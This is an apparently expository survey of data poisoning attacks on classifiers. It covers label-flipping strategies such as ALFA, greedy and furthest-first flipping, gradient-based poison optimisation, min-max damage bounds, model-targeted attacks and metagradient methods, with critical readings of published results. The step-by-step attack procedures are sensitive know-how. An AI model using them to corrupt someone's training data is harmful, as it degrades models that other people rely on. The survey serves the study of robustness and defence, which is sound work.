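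Randomly flipped labels can make logistic regression fail even when a linear rule separates the clean data perfectly. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) restate their 2010 theorem, which covers any convex loss that falls smoothly to zero as the margin grows. For every such loss and every flip rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a dataset that a linear rule classifies perfectly with a clear margin, but on which minimising the loss after uniform flipping gives a linear classifier that misclassifies half of the clean points. The theorem applies to the logistic loss but not to the hinge loss, which has a kink.

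Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) give a small dataset of this kind in *What killed the Convex Booster?*. One version has a point at (1, 0), one at (0.05, 0.25) and two at (0.05, −0.05), all positive. The classifier has no intercept, and the coefficients (1, 0) classify every point correctly. If one label in ten at each location is wrong, logistic regression learns coefficients of about (2.92, 3.54). The two points at (0.05, −0.05) then have a score of −0.03, so the model gets half of the points wrong.

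This happens because a large first coefficient gives a high loss on the wrong labels at (1, 0), so training keeps it small. The other three points, whose first feature is tiny, then have scores close to zero. Raising the second coefficient increases the score of the point at (0.05, 0.25) five times as fast as it lowers the score of each of the other two, so training raises that coefficient too far. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) gives a similar explanation for a related dataset, on which mislabelled points with large margins have too much weight.

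Mansour and colleagues attribute the failure to the linear model rather than the convexity of the loss. They show that decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers can learn the right rule from the same data with the same kind of loss. The true probability of a positive training label is 0.9 everywhere, which a tree can represent but a linear model without an intercept cannot.

Changing the loss does not fully solve the problem. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that uniform flips leave the minimiser unchanged if the losses at margins m and −m add up to the same constant for every m. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, meets this condition. But Long and Servedio construct separable data on which minimising this loss with bounded coefficients gives an error of 50 per cent, even when no labels are flipped.

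### Random and malicious errors

In theory, a learner can tolerate far more random errors than deliberate ones. Angluin and Laird prove that, given enough examples, it can tolerate any rate of uniform flips below 1/2, although finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may take impractically long. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li consider an adversary who has a fixed probability of being able to replace each example with anything. To guarantee an error below α, that probability must be less than α/(1 + α), whatever the algorithm and however large the sample. This means that the budget ε for added poison must be smaller than α. An attacker who adds 10 per cent can therefore, in the worst case, prevent any learner from guaranteeing an error below 10 per cent.

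Their proof uses two candidate rules and four points. Both rules label v positive and x negative. The first also labels u positive and w negative, and the second does the reverse. The rare points u and w each make up 10 per cent of the true examples of their class. The adversary injects copies of u and w with the wrong labels. At a malicious rate of 1/11, every 1,100 examples labelled positive contain on average 900 copies of v, 100 of u and 100 of w, whichever rule is correct. The examples labelled negative have the same mix, with x in place of v. The learner can therefore only guess which rule is correct, and a wrong guess about u or w means an error of 10 per cent in that class.

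This adversary may invent points but never does. Mislabelling u and w is enough, because it makes half of the labels at each of those points wrong. If the adversary spread the same number of flips evenly, about 9 per cent of labels would be wrong at every point, and a learner with enough data could ignore them. The extra damage comes from concentrating the wrong labels where there are few correct ones. Furthest-first flipping isn't random either, but it chooses points by their distance from the boundary.

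An attacker who edits an existing dataset can do more than the adversary of Kearns and Li, who cannot choose which examples to replace. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. They prove that this ability makes essentially no difference for efficient algorithms that must work on any distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, it can make an arbitrarily large difference if the distribution is known in advance.

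These worst-case results show that deliberate errors can be far more harmful than random ones, but not how much more harmful they are on a particular dataset.

### Random flips on image data

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) measured the effect of random flips on two ten-class image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The researchers took 8,000 training images from each, flipped labels in place to a randomly chosen wrong class, and tested on 2,000 clean images. They compared logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees.

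| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Points lost at 5% flips | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
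| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In theory, an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy at these rates, since with ten classes it could tolerate uniform flips of up to 90 per cent. The random forest comes close to that. Its trees may each fit some wrong labels, but they are trained on different samples of the data, so many of their errors probably cancel out, much as in a vote among 25 neighbours. The linear models have a separate coefficient for each of the 784 pixels in each class, or about 7,850 coefficients in total for 8,000 images. With so little data per coefficient, they can fit many of the wrong labels, which makes them fit the right ones less well.

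Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The random forest's loss of 0.75 points amounts to 15 test images, and on Fashion-MNIST the forest appears to do better at 20 per cent flips than at 5. The difference between the forest and logistic regression at 20 per cent is much larger, more than six points on MNIST and nearly five on Fashion-MNIST.

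This matters when random flipping is the baseline. At a 20 per cent budget, an optimised attack could beat it on the random forest by lowering accuracy by a single point, but on logistic regression the attack would have to lower accuracy by more than five to seven points.

### Flipping a rare class

Flipping a few labels can make a classifier misclassify most of a small class if all the flips are in that class. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a neural network to identify vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings in six classes. Cars make up 84.4 per cent of the recordings and trucks 2.7 per cent. Dahme chose truck recordings at random from the training set and relabelled them as cars. With 48 flips, the network classified 95.7 per cent of the test trucks as cars, on average over three seeds, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

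The 48 labels are 0.5 per cent of the whole dataset but 26 per cent of the roughly 182 truck labels in the training set. If Dahme had spread them evenly over all recordings, only about one would have been a truck label.

The result is still surprisingly strong, because in the two-class formula, flipping 26 per cent of a class raises its threshold only to 0.68. Trucks that the clean network recognised with confidence should therefore still have been classified correctly. Dahme acknowledges that the small number of training trucks may explain part of this. Dahme also reports no drop in overall accuracy, although losing nearly all the trucks should have lowered it by about 2.6 points if the clean network had recognised most of them. Either the clean network already misclassified most trucks as something other than cars, or the attacked network did better on other classes.

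The test set is also small. The percentages fit a set of 39 trucks, where 37 errors would be 94.9 per cent. The result for a 2 per cent budget cannot be quite as described, because it would require flipping the labels of 192 trucks, more than the training set contains.

Dahme also argues that an attack on one class can never lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data, whatever the model or method. This is true if the test set has the same class proportions and the predictions for all other classes stay the same. But the flips may also change how the model classifies buses or cars, and the bound does not include those errors. Under the same condition, the bound also applies to groups. An attack that affects only a group with 5 per cent of the test points can lower overall accuracy by at most five points, even if the model gets every member of that group wrong.

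## Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can train a model on the clean data can use it to choose which labels to flip. The simplest method is to rank the points by their distance from the model's decision boundary and flip labels from one end of the ranking. More elaborate attacks also try to predict how training on the flipped labels will change the model. All the attacks in this section flip the labels of existing points without adding new ones.

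### Nearest-first and furthest-first flipping

In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tested flipping the labels nearest to the decision boundary first and flipping the furthest first. Nearest-first flipping resembles the mistakes of a careless labeller, who gets the difficult cases wrong. They liken furthest-first flipping to a malicious labeller, because points far from the boundary are easy to label correctly.

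Flipping a label turns a margin of m into −m. With the logistic loss, this raises the point's loss under the clean model by m, because log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = m. Flipping the label of a point with margin 3 raises its loss from 0.05 to 3.05, while flipping one with margin 0.1 raises it only from 0.64 to 0.74.

Flipping the label of an easy point makes it a hard one, so furthest-first flipping is hard-example injection by an attacker who also controls the labels. This attacker doesn't need the pool to contain hard examples already. The flipped labels are also almost certainly wrong, whereas a naturally hard example may be correctly labelled and improve the model.

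In a linear model, flipped points far from the boundary also push the model in the same direction, whichever class they come from. They push it to shrink or reverse the coefficients it learned from the clean data. Each point's push is roughly proportional to its distance from the boundary, so points close to the boundary have almost no effect in that direction. Their effects in other directions largely cancel if the attacker flips similar points from both classes.

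### The search for the best flips

Neither ranking accounts for how the model changes as labels are flipped. A flip that does little by itself may do much more after ten others have moved the boundary, so the attacker has to judge a set of flips as a whole, by training a model on the data with those flips. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to test every set of 20 flips among 300 training points, but stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ such sets, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ years. Without the results of a full search, they could not say how close their own attack came to the optimum.

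Researchers have since found exact solutions for some small problems. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) replace the training step with the mathematical conditions a trained SVM must satisfy. This turns the nested problem into a single mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method also covers very wide neural networks, which behave like SVMs.

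One test used a network of scientific papers with two classes and only 20 labelled examples. On average, the worst possible single label flip changed 13.6 per cent of a graph neural network's test predictions, the worst two flips changed 44.4 per cent, and the worst three changed 53.2 per cent.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit of this method at a few hundred training points. It also gives a much faster exact method for SVMs with a strong enough penalty on large coefficients. Such a model classifies a test case by a weighted vote of the training labels, where each weight depends on how similar the training case is to the test case but not on any of the labels. The best way to change one prediction is therefore to flip the labels that support it, starting with the strongest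 support, until the prediction changes.

That solves the problem for a single test point, but an indiscriminate attacker must choose one set of flips for all test points. At a budget of 0.2 on the same network of papers, Sabanayagam and colleagues could not guarantee any prediction of a graph neural network against an attack aimed at that prediction alone, but more than 40 per cent of the predictions would survive any single set of flips.

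### The greedy flip attack

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes an attack that chooses the labels to flip one at a time. The attacker has a validation set from the same distribution as the victim's data. The algorithm flips the label of one training point, retrains the model, records the average loss on the validation set and restores the label. After doing this for every point, it keeps the flip that caused the highest loss. It repeats the process with the remaining points until it has flipped as many labels as the budget allows.

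The attack accounts for how the model changes in response to a flip, but it considers only one more flip at a time. It can miss two flips that have little effect separately but a large effect together, and it never reverses an earlier flip. It also takes a lot of computation. Choosing 20 flips among 100 points takes 1,810 training runs, and choosing 211 among the 2,111 clean COMPAS points of Chang and colleagues would take about 423,000.

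Paudice and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier with 100 training points and 100 validation points, over ten random splits of the data. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels multiplied the average test error by 2.8 on a breast-cancer dataset, by 6.0 on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, and by 4.5 on Spambase. How serious these increases are depends on the error without poisoning, since a sixfold increase could take it from 2 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 48 per cent.

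They did not compare the attack with random or furthest-first flips. The comparison would have been useful because they expect an attack like theirs to flip points far from the boundary, and their defence relies on that expectation. If they are right, furthest-first flipping might have done similar damage with one training run instead of 1,810.

An attacker with access to the labels throughout training can avoid retraining. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), the attacker chooses new flips in every round so that the gradient used for the model's next update is poorly aligned with the clean one.

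### How ALFA works

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's Adversarial Label Flips Attack (ALFA) replaces the test error with an objective that is easier to optimise. It searches for a set of labels with a high loss under a model trained on the clean data and a low loss under a model trained on the flipped labels. A model that fits such labels well must differ from the clean model, so it should do badly on the correct labels.

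Let f be the old model, f′ the new one, zᵢ the label of point i after the attack and V the hinge loss. Leaving out a constant, ALFA minimises

γ Σ [V(zᵢ, f′(xᵢ)) − V(zᵢ, f(xᵢ))] + ‖f′‖²,

where the last term penalises large coefficients and γ sets the balance between loss and penalty. The minimum is over both the labels and the new model. This removes the conflict that makes the original problem so hard, in which the attacker maximises a loss while the victim minimises one.

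Choosing whole labels is still a hard combinatorial problem, so ALFA relaxes it. Each training point enters twice, once with its original label and once with the opposite label. The flipped copy has a weight q between 0 and 1, and the original has the weight 1 − q. If every flip costs the same, the weights q may add up to no more than the number of flips allowed. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

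1. Train an SVM on the clean data and record the loss of every point under both of its possible labels.
2. Set all losses under the new model to zero as a starting guess.
3. Hold the new model's losses fixed and find the best weights q. This is a linear program.
4. Hold the weights fixed and train an SVM on the weighted copies. This is a quadratic program, and it gives the new model's losses.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the result settles, which usually takes five to ten rounds.
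6. Flip the labels with the largest weights q.

With equal costs, the linear program ranks the points by the gain from flipping each one. This gain is h(m) − h(m′), where m is the point's margin under the old model, m′ is its margin under the new one, and both are measured against the original label. The function h(m) = max(0, 1 + m) − max(0, 1 − m) rises with m. In the first round the new model's losses are all zero, so the gain is h(m) and the program picks the points with the largest margins. ALFA therefore starts with furthest-first flips, except that it leaves out distant points that the clean model gets wrong.

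In later rounds, ALFA favours points whose margins have dropped the most. Suppose one point's margin falls from 3 under the old model to 2.5 under the new one, while another's falls from 2 to −1. Furthest-first flipping picks the first point, which has the larger margin. ALFA picks the second, which has a gain of 5 compared with 0.5 for the first, because the new model already gives it the wrong label. The flips therefore tend to reinforce one another.

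Steps 3 and 4 never worsen the objective, but they can settle on a set of flips that is not the best one. The objective is also only a proxy for test error. ALFA starts from the furthest-first flips and improves on them according to this objective, so if it does less damage than furthest-first, the objective is probably a poor proxy in that case.

### The 2012 comparison

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with random, nearest-first and furthest-first flipping on ten datasets. They drew training sets of 100, 200 and 300 points and test sets of 800 points, all split equally between the two classes, and averaged the results over 60 repetitions. For each strategy, they measured the share of labels it had to flip to raise the error to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

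They attacked linear SVMs and SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. An RBF kernel scores a case by its similarity to the training points, which decreases with distance, so the boundary can curve. The table shows the results for 200 training points, as percentages of labels flipped.

| Dataset | Linear: random | Linear: furthest-first | Linear: ALFA | RBF: random | RBF: furthest-first | RBF: ALFA |
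|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 43.7 | 27.1 | 29.8 | 31.5 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| acoustic | 41.5 | 18.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| connect-4 | 40.1 | 24.4 | 27.5 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| covtype | 37.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| dna | 42.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| gisette | 47.0 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 28.4 | 17.8 |
| ijcnn1 | 37.9 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 19.4 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| letter | 40.2 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 31.0 | 14.1 | 10.9 |
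| seismic | 40.7 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| satimage | 45.4 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Average | 41.6 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 17.2 | 11.0 |

With the linear kernel, ALFA needed fewer flips than furthest-first on five datasets and more on four, and they tied on gisette. Some differences are tiny, such as the gap on seismic, which is less than one label out of 200. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels, but their figures support this only for the RBF kernel, where ALFA beat furthest-first on all ten datasets. The same was true with 100 and 300 training points.

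On the linear SVM, ALFA beat random flips on all of the ten datasets except dna, and needed 14.3 percentage points fewer flips on average. Furthest-first also beat random flips on nine datasets, and needed 14.1 points fewer. Almost all of ALFA's advantage came from flipping easy points, and the optimisation added very little. Beating random flips is therefore no evidence that an attack needed to be optimised. The optimisation did matter with the RBF kernel, where ALFA needed 15.9 points fewer flips than random flipping and furthest-first needed 9.7 points fewer.

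The kernels probably differ because flipping a point's label in a linear model changes coefficients that affect every prediction, while in an RBF model it mostly affects predictions near that point. The points with the largest margins also tend to have many correctly labelled neighbours, which would outweigh a single wrong label. ALFA can concentrate its flips where earlier flips have already moved the boundary.

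The RBF figures call for some care because the experimenters used the same γ for every dataset, which may have left some of the SVMs poorly tuned. The average share that ALFA needed also rose from 8.0 per cent with 100 training points to 12.6 with 300, which suggests that small training sets make RBF models look more fragile than they would be with more data. For both kernels, the share needed to reach 50 per cent error is weak evidence of which attack is stronger at a budget of 0.05.

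### Errors above 50 per cent

An SVM trained on completely reversed labels makes the opposite prediction everywhere, so its error is 100 per cent minus the clean error. Furthest-first flipping can partly produce this effect. Flipping the labels of distant positives and distant negatives makes those points consistent with a reversed rule, which the SVM may learn. With the RBF kernel, furthest-first flipping pushed the error above 50 per cent on a9a, connect-4 and letter, while the error under ALFA tended to stay at about 50 per cent.

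On a balanced test set, a model with an error of 60 per cent is more informative than one with 50 per cent, because reversing its predictions gives an error of 40 per cent. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert criticise furthest-first for producing such models, which they attribute to the strategy ignoring how the classifier reacts. Their criticism is fair if the victim discovers the high error rate. A victim with no trusted labels would use the model as it is and get 60 per cent of cases wrong, which is worse than guessing.

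The same symmetry explains why nearest-first did so badly. Flipping the nearest 70 per cent of labels gives every point the opposite label from flipping the furthest 30 per cent, so the two errors add up to 100 per cent. If furthest-first reaches 50 per cent error at some share of flips, nearest-first should reach it at roughly the remaining share, so testing nearest-first as well adds almost no information on this measure. On a9a with the linear kernel, the shares were 27.1 per cent for furthest-first and 72.2 per cent for nearest-first. The averages over all ten datasets were 27.5 and 70.8 per cent.

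By symmetry, random flips should give an average error of exactly 50 per cent when half of the labels are wrong, and normally a lower error before that. But in the table they reach 50 per cent error at 41.6 per cent of labels with the linear kernel and 26.9 per cent with the RBF kernel. Most likely, each figure is an average of the points at which individual runs first reached 50 per cent error. A run whose error fluctuates can get there early by chance, especially if the clean model was weak. On covtype with the RBF kernel and 100 training points, random flipping needed only 2.5 labels on average. The table may therefore make random flips look more effective than they are.

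### Tuned models and other flip attacks

A follow-up study tuned each SVM by cross-validation and found a similar pattern. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, used five datasets with 500 training points each. They tested ALFA and three other attacks:

- alfa-cr treats the labels as continuous numbers, follows the gradient of the damage and converts the most altered labels into flips.
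- alfa-tilt, which revises an attack from *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), generates many partly random sets of flips and picks one by how far it turns the boundary.
- Correlated clusters grows several sets of flips at once, retrains to measure the error each causes and discards the worst. Unlike the greedy attack, it can undo a flip.

With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the four attacks raised the error to nearly 50 per cent in many cases where random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips barely reached 30 per cent. But Xiao, Biggio and colleagues also report that furthest-first flips worked fairly well against linear SVMs and poorly against RBF-kernel SVMs. So tuning does not seem to explain the difference between the kernels in the 2012 results.

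The correlated clusters attack was often the strongest, and with the RBF kernel it raised the error to almost 50 per cent on dna and seismic. But it took much more computing time, and ALFA and alfa-tilt achieved similar results on acoustic and ijcnn1 in far less time.

In their tests on artificial data, the researchers drew ten random sets of labels to flip and kept the most damaging set. This is a tougher baseline than a single random draw, and its ten training runs are comparable to the five to ten rounds ALFA usually takes.

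## How optimised attacks build their poison

An attacker who can add new points has many more options than one who can only flip existing labels. The attacks in this section all add poisoned points to the clean set, and most let the attacker choose those points' features freely within some range.

### The bilevel problem

Let D be the clean set, A the added poison and T a set of clean test points. Let L(θ; S) be the total loss on the set S of a model with parameters θ. The attacker's problem is to

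maximise L(θ̂; T) over all permitted A, where θ̂ minimises L(θ; D ∪ A).

This kind of nested problem is called a bilevel problem. An attacker without access to the test set can use other clean data instead.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, explain that optimising poison is difficult mainly because it affects the test loss only through the trained parameters, which depend on the poison in a complicated way. Even if the victim's problem is convex, with no false minima, the attacker's usually isn't. The test loss may rise and fall several times as a poisoned point moves, so a search that only moves uphill can stop at a local maximum. An attacker who must choose points from a pool has no gradient to follow. The COMPAS pool of Chang and colleagues holds 2,639 points, and there are about 10³¹⁸ ways to choose 211 of them.

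Attackers therefore solve an easier problem instead. There are four main families of methods.

### Gradient ascent on the features

The first family starts with some poison and repeatedly changes its features in the direction that raises the loss on held-out data fastest. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, do this for a single point added to an SVM's training set. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, and has a separate validation set. The attack has five steps:

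1. Copy a point from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data and this point.
3. Work out how a small change in each feature of the point would change the validation loss.
4. Move the point a small, fixed distance in the direction of steepest increase.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss has almost stopped rising.

Step 3 is the hard one, and it uses implicit differentiation. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the poisoned point x moves slightly, the parameters must shift so that the gradient stays at zero, which gives

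dθ̂/dx = −H⁻¹B.

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and B describes how the gradient changes as x moves. Multiplying this shift by the slope of the validation loss with respect to the parameters gives the direction to move x.

The simplest example is a model with one parameter θ, trained to minimise the sum of ½(θ − x)² over 100 clean points and one poisoned point. The trained value is the mean of the 101 points. H is 101 and B is −1, so the formula gives 1/101, which is how far the mean moves when one point moves by 1.

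In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues note that for a model with p parameters, the time to compute and invert H grows with p³ and the memory with p². For one of their targets, a small image network with more than 450,000 parameters, H would have about 2 × 10¹¹ entries and take up some 800 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Some methods avoid writing out H, but the formula still requires the victim's training to have converged almost exactly, which is rarely true of neural networks.

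Their alternative, back-gradient optimisation, drops that requirement. The attacker trains the model for a limited number of steps, between 80 and 200 in their spam and malware experiments. The algorithm then goes through the steps in reverse and adds up how the poisoned point affected each one. To save memory, it recovers the earlier parameters by undoing each update instead of storing them.

The algorithm undoes each training step only approximately, because it uses the gradient at the later parameters instead of the earlier ones. Suppose training minimises ½θ² from θ = 1 with a step size of 0.1. The first step takes θ to 0.9, but undoing it gives 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99 instead of 1. After 100 steps forward and 100 back, θ would be 0.37.

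Gradient ascent can also fail if the starting point lies too far on the correct side of the boundary for its new label. The point then has no influence on the SVM, so its gradient is zero and the search stops. With a linear SVM, the validation loss can keep growing as the point moves outwards, so the result depends on the limits set for the features. The hinge loss has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere, so Koh and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. Labels have no gradient, so the attacker fixes them at the start. When there are several poisoned points, Muñoz-González and colleagues move one at a time and may go through the set more than once.

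Koh and colleagues prove that, for SVMs and logistic regression, if the permitted region for each class is convex, any parameters that an attacker can produce with varied poison can also be produced with copies of two points, one from each class. The attacker then only has to search over the positions of two points instead of hundreds. This may also explain part of the advantage over random baselines, because copies of one point all pull the model in the same direction, whereas the pulls of randomly chosen points partly cancel out.

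The attacks in all three papers start from copies of real points, usually chosen at random, with their labels flipped. The loss before the first optimisation step is therefore a random-flip baseline, which researchers can report without extra work. Any damage beyond that comes from moving the features, which an attacker limited to adversarial labelling cannot do.

### The min–max method

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, make the problem easier by changing the attacker's objective. They first replace the test loss with the loss on the clean training data, which should be similar if the dataset is large and the model doesn't overfit. They then add the loss on the poison itself. This can only raise the total, since losses are never negative. The attacker now tries to maximise the same quantity that the victim minimises:

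max over A of min over θ of L(θ; D ∪ A)/n.

If the order of the two operations is swapped, the problem becomes to find the θ that minimises

U(θ) = L(θ; D)/n + ε × (the highest loss of any permitted point under θ).

The second term is simple because, for a fixed θ, the worst possible poison is εn copies of the permitted point with the highest loss. The algorithm builds the poison one point at a time:

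1. Start with all parameters at zero.
2. Find the permitted point with the highest loss under the current parameters and add it to the poison.
3. Take a small step that reduces the clean loss plus ε times the loss of that point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are εn poisoned points.

The attacker needs the clean data, the victim's loss function, the budget and a bounded set of permitted points. If the attacker can choose the features freely, finding the worst point is a separate optimisation problem, though for an SVM it is a small quadratic program for each label. If the attacker must choose from a pool, it scores every candidate. For the COMPAS pool, 211 rounds take about 557,000 loss calculations, each a short sum over the features. The greedy flip attack, by contrast, retrains the model for every candidate it tries.

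The main weakness is that the objective includes the loss on the poison. In the earlier example of 2,111 identical clean points and 211 copies with the opposite label, the objective after training is 0.335, but 0.240 of this comes from the poison, which the model still gets wrong. The clean loss is only 0.095, and accuracy hasn't changed. An attack can therefore reach a high objective with points that the clean data outweigh. As noted earlier, this probably happened to the unconstrained models of Chang and colleagues.

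### An upper bound on the damage

The min–max method also limits how much damage any permitted attack could do. For every θ, U(θ) is at least as high as the training loss that the worst permitted poison can cause. The algorithm keeps the lowest value it finds, called U*. Since the clean loss is part of the training loss, no permitted poison of that size can raise the clean loss above U*.

The bound on the loss also limits the error rate. Under the hinge loss, every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate cannot exceed U*. Under the logistic loss, a misclassified point has a loss of at least log 2 (about 0.69), so the error rate cannot exceed U*/log 2.

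Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to two SVMs, one that tells handwritten 1s from 7s and one that tells pictures of dogs from pictures of fish. In both cases the victim used the true centre of each class to discard outliers. At ε = 0.3, the upper bounds on the error were 7 per cent for the digits and 10 per cent for the animals, and the strongest attack they tried raised it to at most 4 per cent. A better attack could therefore have raised the error on the digits by only a few more points.

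A simple baseline shows that a certain amount of damage is possible, but not how much more a cleverer attacker could do. If the baseline already comes close to the upper bound on damage, a new attack has little room to beat it.

The bound holds only if the loss is convex, the clean training loss is close to the test loss, removing outliers does not change the clean data much, and the set of permitted points stays fixed whatever the attacker does. When the victim in the digits experiment estimated the class centres from the poisoned data, an attack shifted those centres and raised the error to 40 per cent.

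A valid bound may still be far too high. If the 211 mislabelled copies in the example above were the only permitted poison, U* would be at least 0.335. The limit on the error rate would be 48 per cent, although the poison causes no errors.

The algorithm also guarantees that the gap between U* and the training loss its attack causes is at most the regret divided by the number of poisoned points. Regret is how much worse a sequence of models did in total than the best single model chosen in hindsight. For many algorithms, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, so after 211 steps the gap would be at most about 0.07 times a constant that depends on the data. A small gap means the attack is close to the best possible for the min–max objective, though not necessarily for test accuracy.

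### Aiming for a bad model

In a third family of attacks, the attacker first chooses the parameters of a bad model, then looks for poison that makes the victim learn them. Fixing the target reduces the victim's training problem to the simple condition that the gradients of the clean and poisoned points sum to zero at those parameters.

A good target has a high test loss but a fairly low loss on the clean training data, since otherwise a small amount of poison could not make the victim learn it. Koh and colleagues find candidates by training on the clean data plus many copies of test points with flipped labels. In some of their settings for a spam dataset of 4,137 clean emails, the flipped copies far outnumber the clean emails, although the attack itself may add only 124 points.

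The attacker then searches for two poisoned points, one per class, whose repeated copies bring the sum of the gradients as close to zero as possible. For an SVM, this is a convex problem once the number of copies in each class is fixed. On the spam data, with a victim that filtered out outliers, this attack reached a test error of 17 per cent in 27 seconds, while gradient ascent took 286 minutes even with a graphics processor.

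The search takes so little compute that the attacker can try many versions. Koh and colleagues used 48 targets and seven splits between the classes, which gave their attacker 336 combinations to try, compared with one attempt for a baseline that makes a single random draw. Their attacker also sees the test set.

In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) add poison one point at a time. In each round they train a model on the clean data and the poison so far, then add the point whose loss under this model most exceeds its loss under the target model. The min–max method uses only the loss under the current model, so it may choose a point that no useful model would fit. Subtracting the loss under the target model rules out such points. ALFA similarly selects labels that fit the new model but not the old one.

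The attacker needs to know the clean data and the training process, and may choose any features and labels in the input space. The method requires one training run per poisoned point, though adding two copies at a time roughly halved the running time and made the attack only slightly weaker. For convex models, the victim's model provably approaches any target model that some training data could produce. After T poisoned points, the largest difference in loss between the two models is at most proportional to log(T)/T. But the theorem doesn't limit the number of points, so it doesn't show that a given budget is enough.

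They also derive a minimum number of points for each target. Any rival model that fits the clean data better than the target has a head start, and the poison must make up for it. Leaving out the penalty on large coefficients, the attacker needs at least

(clean loss of the target − clean loss of the rival) / (largest amount by which one point can favour the target)

points. In one test on handwritten 1s and 7s, the attack added 1,737 points to 13,007 clean ones to bring an SVM close to a target with about 5 per cent error. The minimum for the model it produced was 874. An attack that needed only half the poison might therefore exist. This figure applies to one particular model, and another model with the same error rate might be easier to reach. It is therefore not a limit on damage in the way that U* is.

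*Gradient Cancelling*, the attack in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), works directly on the gradient condition. If g(D) and g(A) are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned points at the target parameters, the attack looks for poison with

g(D)/(1 + ε) + ε g(A)/(1 + ε) ≈ 0.

The attack starts with εn poison points and uses gradient descent to move their features within the permitted range until the sum is as small as possible. The attacker does not have to retrain the victim's model during this search.

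In logistic regression, the clean contributions (p − y)x at the target parameters might add up to a vector of length 300. If no permitted feature vector is longer than 2, each poisoned point can cancel a length of at most 2, so the attacker needs a budget of at least 150 points, again ignoring the penalty. For a neural network, cancelling the gradient may not be enough, because training that starts from random parameters could stop at the target but might end up somewhere else.

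### Differentiating through the whole training run

The fourth family calculates how each poisoned point affects the final model by tracing its influence through every training step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues call the resulting gradient a metagradient in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). Unlike implicit differentiation, this method does not require training to have converged, and it gives the exact gradient for that training run.

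Software can differentiate through long calculations, but it normally has to store the intermediate results. For a whole training run, these would take up terabytes, even with a small model trained on handwritten digits. The REPLAY algorithm saves the state of training at only a few points and reruns the stretches between them as needed. For T training steps and a user-chosen branching factor k, it stores about k·logₖT states and runs the training 1 + logₖT times. With 4,096 steps and k = 16, that is about 48 stored states and four training runs. Because REPLAY repeats the steps instead of undoing them, it avoids the error that builds up in back-gradient optimisation.

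A single metagradient requires that much computation, and an attack needs a new one each time it changes the poison. The reruns must also match the original run exactly, so the attacker has to fix the order of the data and all other random choices. If the victim shuffles the data differently, the attacker has computed the metagradient for a slightly different training run.

With ordinary training routines, Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite or useless metagradients, because tiny changes to the data could make the slope change abruptly. They therefore redesigned the training routine to be "metasmooth", which they measure by training the model three times with slightly different settings and checking how much the slope changes between runs. An attack found this way may be less effective against a victim who trains in the usual way. In their own test on the image collection CIFAR-10,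 the attack lowered accuracy from 92 to 78 per cent.

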